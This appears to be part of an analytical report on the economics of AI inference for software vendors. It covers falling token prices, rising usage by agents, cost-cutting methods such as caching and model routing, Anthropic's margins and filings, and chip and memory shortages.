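If AI requests became as cheap as hosting, vendors could return to flat fees and margins of around 80%. Costs have nearly fallen that far for some features, but they keep growing for others because customers move to better models and run longer jobs on them.

### How fast prices have fallen

Prices have fallen fastest for a fixed level of ability, such as the performance that only the best models offered a year earlier. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability falls by 80 to 90% a year, or five to ten times. The invented vendor with the $30 seat now spends $5.85 a seat on AI. A year later, it would spend between 59 cents and $1.17 if its users' habits stayed the same, and its gross margin would recover from 60.5% to between 76% and 78%.

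Epoch AI cautions that many of the cheap replacements are distilled, meaning that a developer trained a small model to imitate a large one, and that these models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. It adds that the fall in prices may slow, because a model below a certain size probably can't handle a wide range of agent tasks.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked prices within price tiers instead of at a fixed level of ability and found a slower decline. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years (a 47% annual decline) and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years (36%). Models in each tier also improve over time, so buyers get part of the gain as better answers. Flagship prices showed no clear trend. Du attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and cost, on average, 31.5 times as much as other models.

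Some of the fall in model prices may come from shrinking markups. According to *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, prices of openly licensed models have fallen much more slowly than prices overall. Any cloud company can host and sell these models, so competition probably keeps their prices close to the cost of computing. If so, computing costs have fallen less than overall prices have.

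### What customers do with cheaper tokens

Few customers stay with last year's level of AI capability. Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

Anthropic cut the input price of its Opus models from $15 to $5 per million tokens in November 2025. The average price it received per token still rose because most of the volume moved from the cheaper Sonnet to Opus, according to SemiAnalysis's *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026). By autumn 2026 Opus cost $4, but Anthropic also sold the more powerful Fable 5.1 at $10, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The price of Google's new models tripled each year, according to Tunguz (2026).

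A vendor's bill depends on the amount of work as well as the price:

AI cost per seat = price per token × tokens per task × tasks per seat

Suppose the price per token falls by 80%, but the hypothetical vendor replaces a simple assistant with an agent that uses five times as many tokens per task, and users give it twice as many tasks. Total tokens rise tenfold, so the AI cost doubles. The table compares a flat $30 seat fee with a $30 seat fee plus separate billing for all AI use at cost plus 20%.

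| | At the start | Price falls, same use | Price falls, ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $3.00 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Tokens per task | 19,500 | 19,500 | 97,500 |
| Tasks per seat | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **AI cost per seat** | **$5.85** | **$1.17** | **$11.70** |
| Gross profit, flat fee | $18.15 | $22.83 | $12.30 |
| Gross margin, flat fee | 60.5% | 76% | 41% |
| Gross profit, AI billed separately | $25.17 | $24.23 | $26.34 |
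| Gross margin, AI billed separately | 68% | 77% | 60% |

An 80% price cut lowers the bill only if token use rises less than fivefold. Agents can easily use up the saving. The research agent described earlier cost about 22 times as much as a simple question, even with caching. If one question in five required that agent, the average cost per task would rise about fivefold.

Friedman (2026), in *The More AI Costs Fall, The More You'll Spend*, compares this with coal in nineteenth-century Britain, where the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led the country to burn more coal. Friedman concludes that cheaper inference won't restore software margins. The comparison explains larger bills better than it explains lower profits, because rising consumption was good for anyone who sold coal by the ton. The vendor that bills AI separately is in the same position.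 Its gross profit is highest when use grows tenfold, although its gross margin is then lowest.

Better models, which can do work that earlier ones couldn't, have probably raised bills more than cheaper tokens have. The purchase data in the previous section suggest that spending barely changes when only the price does. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. The $600 million is about 3.4% of what its third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been, so customers' bills reflected little of the steep fall in the price of a given level of ability.

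### How vendors cut the cost of a request

A vendor can also lower its bill without waiting for its supplier to cut prices, though most methods make the product slower or less reliable, or take engineers' time.

A vendor can send easy requests to a small model, which cut the cost of some tasks at AT&T by up to 56%. It can also use ordinary code for fixed steps. Rajaram describes how Notion does this for steps such as a database query that an agent would otherwise rewrite every morning. But a small model may give worse answers. Suppose it saves two cents a request but gets one more answer in 100 wrong, and an employee paid $30 an hour needs five minutes to fix each error. The errors cost the customer 2.5 cents a request, more than the vendor saves, but the vendor's accounts would show only the saving until customers started to leave. Murphy, who runs a translation company, also warns that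 a cheap translation has little value if people have to correct it.

Caching lowers the cost of using a model without changing its answers. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Opus 4.7 cost an average of $0.99 per million tokens when used by agents, although its list prices were $5 for input and $25 for output. Over 90% of the input came from the cache at 50 cents per million tokens, and in the firm's own coding work the agents read about 300 tokens for every one they wrote. Without caching, the average would have been about $5.07, so caching saved roughly 80%.

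Switching to a smaller model partway through a task can raise costs, because one model can't use another's cache. When an agent's context has reached 100,000 tokens, reading it for the first time with a model at half Claude Sonnet 5.5's list price would cost ten cents, several times the cost of reading it from Sonnet's cache. A vendor therefore saves the most by choosing a model at the start of a task and staying with it.

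Batching means answering several requests at once on the same machine. The machine has to read the whole model from memory to write each token, and PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) explains that the requests in a batch share that read. In the Microsoft data described earlier, St. Amant and colleagues found that grouping requests of similar length roughly halved the number of AI chips needed.

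Requests that share a machine can delay one another. When Microsoft's machines took requests of all lengths in turn, the median wait for the first word was 5.9 times as long as it would have been without a queue, and the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 101 times as long. Grouping similar requests reduces this interference, but a provider still has to limit batch size to keep answers fast. A vendor that rents a model by the token can't arrange the batches itself, but it can get a discount from Anthropic for work that doesn't need an immediate answer. That option suits overnight reports better than chat.

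Training or hosting a model can save more. Silvia, a personal finance company, replaced most outside models with its own specialised models and model-selection system, running on its own machines. According to Rajaram, work that had cost about $5,000 now costs $150, or about 97% less. This takes engineers. If a vendor needed two, at a combined $400,000 a year, a 97% saving would cover their pay only if the vendor had been spending more than $412,000 a year on outside models.

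Idle machines can also eliminate the saving. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites a study in which a million output tokens cost between $0.21 and $15.25 on identical chips, depending mainly on how heavily the chips were used. The higher figure exceeds the $10 that Anthropic charges for a million output tokens from Sonnet 5.5. A small vendor whose customers all work the same hours would pay for chips that sit unused at night.

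Limiting the heaviest users' usage reduces cost without engineering work. Figma's delivery costs fell by $2.8 million, or nearly 5%, in its first full quarter of enforcing limits, though cheaper models may have contributed. Users who reach a limit have to stop, wait or pay, and some may be the customers who get the most from the product. Limits can also be too loose to help much. A subscriber to OpenAI's $200 ChatGPT Pro plan could use about $14,000 of tokens a month at list prices before reaching the plan's limits, according to CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026).

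A vendor that had never used caching could probably add it and bring an AI cost of $11.70 a seat back to $5.85 or less. But it can make that saving only once, while usage can keep rising.

### Who keeps the gain

When computing gets cheaper, the model developer decides how much of the saving to pass on. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38% to over 70% since the start of the year. This implies that its computing cost per dollar of token sales fell from 62 cents to less than 30 cents. If Anthropic had kept its margin at 38%, it could have sold a dollar's worth of tokens for about 48 cents.

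They credit the rise to better software and newer chips. They expect Anthropic to keep the gain because customers will pay extra for the best model, and no developer can take all its rivals' customers by cutting prices, since none has enough machines to serve the whole market.

Anthropic's prospectus, published before it listed its shares in November 2026, allows a partial check. The third-quarter figures below come from Sacra. The second-quarter cost follows from Sacra's ratio of revenue to computing costs, and the first-quarter cost is the nine-month total minus the other two quarters.

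| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Computing and infrastructure, $ billion | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | about 3.4 | 28% |
| Second | 11.6 | about 5.6 | 52% |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | 42% |

The last column shows the minimum margin on inference rather than a gross margin, because the computing figure also includes other work, such as developing new models. The inference margin must have been at least 52% in the second quarter, which supports a large rise from 38%. At a 70% margin, paying customers' requests would have used about $3.5 billion of the $5.6 billion. This is plausible for a company that also trains large models, but the total doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on each.

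Other published margins probably measure different things. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a higher figure. If that figure describes inference in the second quarter, paying customers' requests used less than a third of Anthropic's computing budget. Before the filing, PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that quarter's gross margin at about 44%. That is below the floor, but a company's gross margin also reflects other costs, such as support staff. CodeSOTA cites reported margins of 33 to 40% at OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged across all their products.

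Competition could move some of this gain to software vendors. Sacra describes aggressive price cuts by OpenAI, and relays a Forbes report that the legal-software firm Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered Spellbook's market. Vendors can also put pressure on suppliers by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By October 2026, according to Rajaram, these models accounted for more than a quarter of what customers of the cloud company Vercel spent on AI through its service.

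How much pressure these models exert depends on their quality. Matsuoka reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matches or beats the best closed models on tests of long coding and agent tasks at about a sixth of the price. A month before its release, Nishball and colleagues wrote that open models were noticeably worse at real office work, regardless of their benchmark scores. Both could be right, and a vendor could check whether an open model is good enough for its product by trying it on a sample of its own customers' requests.

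A software vendor may not keep the saving when its supplier cuts prices. If the vendor charges a flat fee, it keeps the saving until a rival lowers its price. If its credits follow token prices, as GitHub's do, the customer gets the saving immediately.

### Scarce chips and memory

Shortages have raised computing costs. Nishball and colleagues reported in May 2026 that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, and that one-year rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip were 40% above their October 2025 low. Matsuoka estimates that memory makes up 40 to 50% of the cost of an AI chip's parts. He expects little new factory capacity before 2027 or 2028, and one large memory maker has warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

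In its prospectus, the model developer Anthropic lists $5.0 billion of third-quarter computing under short-term commitments. That was half its computing bill for the quarter. Anthropic writes that this computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable multi-year capacity, as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, which Nolan attributes largely to the short-term capacity.

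So far, higher efficiency has outweighed the shortage. According to Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia's GB300 systems produce about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the H100 and cost about 70% more to own and run. Their cost per token is therefore about a tenth of the H100's, so even a 40% rise in rents would undo only a small part of the gain. These figures assume the best configuration of each chip, which many companies won't achieve.

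Scarcity mainly affects which companies can get the savings. In Matsuoka's model, a company buying new chips in 2026 pays 3.2 times as much to move the same amount of data from memory as a company running older chips it has already paid for. A software vendor that buys machines now to avoid its supplier's markup could have higher costs than the supplier.

### Whether the gap will close

The argument that the margin gap is temporary is strongest for features that do a fixed task. Summarising a customer record or finding late tasks requires only a fixed level of model ability, and people's working hours limit how often they use these features. If the price of that ability falls by 80% a year, a light user who costs 50 cents a month now will cost 2 cents in two years. GitHub's code completions, which are still unmetered on paid plans, have probably become cheaper to serve in this way. The rising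 margins that ICONIQ's executives expect on AI products are consistent with this.

Suppliers may also have to share more of their gains. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's first filing listed $630 billion of computing contracts, and that the company can't cancel 70% of them by value. If demand grew more slowly than expected, Anthropic would have to pay for idle machines and would have good reason to sell tokens cheaply. Matsuoka gives a 25% probability to a crash in which AI computing becomes a cheap commodity, and the same probability to a few owners of older machines controlling the market.

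The gap is more likely to last for agents, because customers want them to do harder work each year. A vendor that keeps last year's model to save money may lose customers to a rival with the newest one. Model prices were falling in 2025, but a benchmark report cited by Friedman found that early-stage software companies' gross margins had dropped by nearly ten percentage points in a year. He considers AI the likely cause, though young firms' margins also change for other reasons.

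Charging for agents prevents losses but doesn't restore the old gross margin. A vendor that charges cost plus 20% earns a gross margin of about 17% on AI use, however cheap tokens become, so its overall margin falls as agents make up more of its revenue. To earn 80% on AI use, it would have to charge five times what the computing costs. That is possible when customers compare the price with the cost of an employee's time, as they do with Intercom's Fin. But rivals can undercut such prices. HubSpot charges 50 cents for a resolved conversation, about half of Fin's price for the same kind of result.
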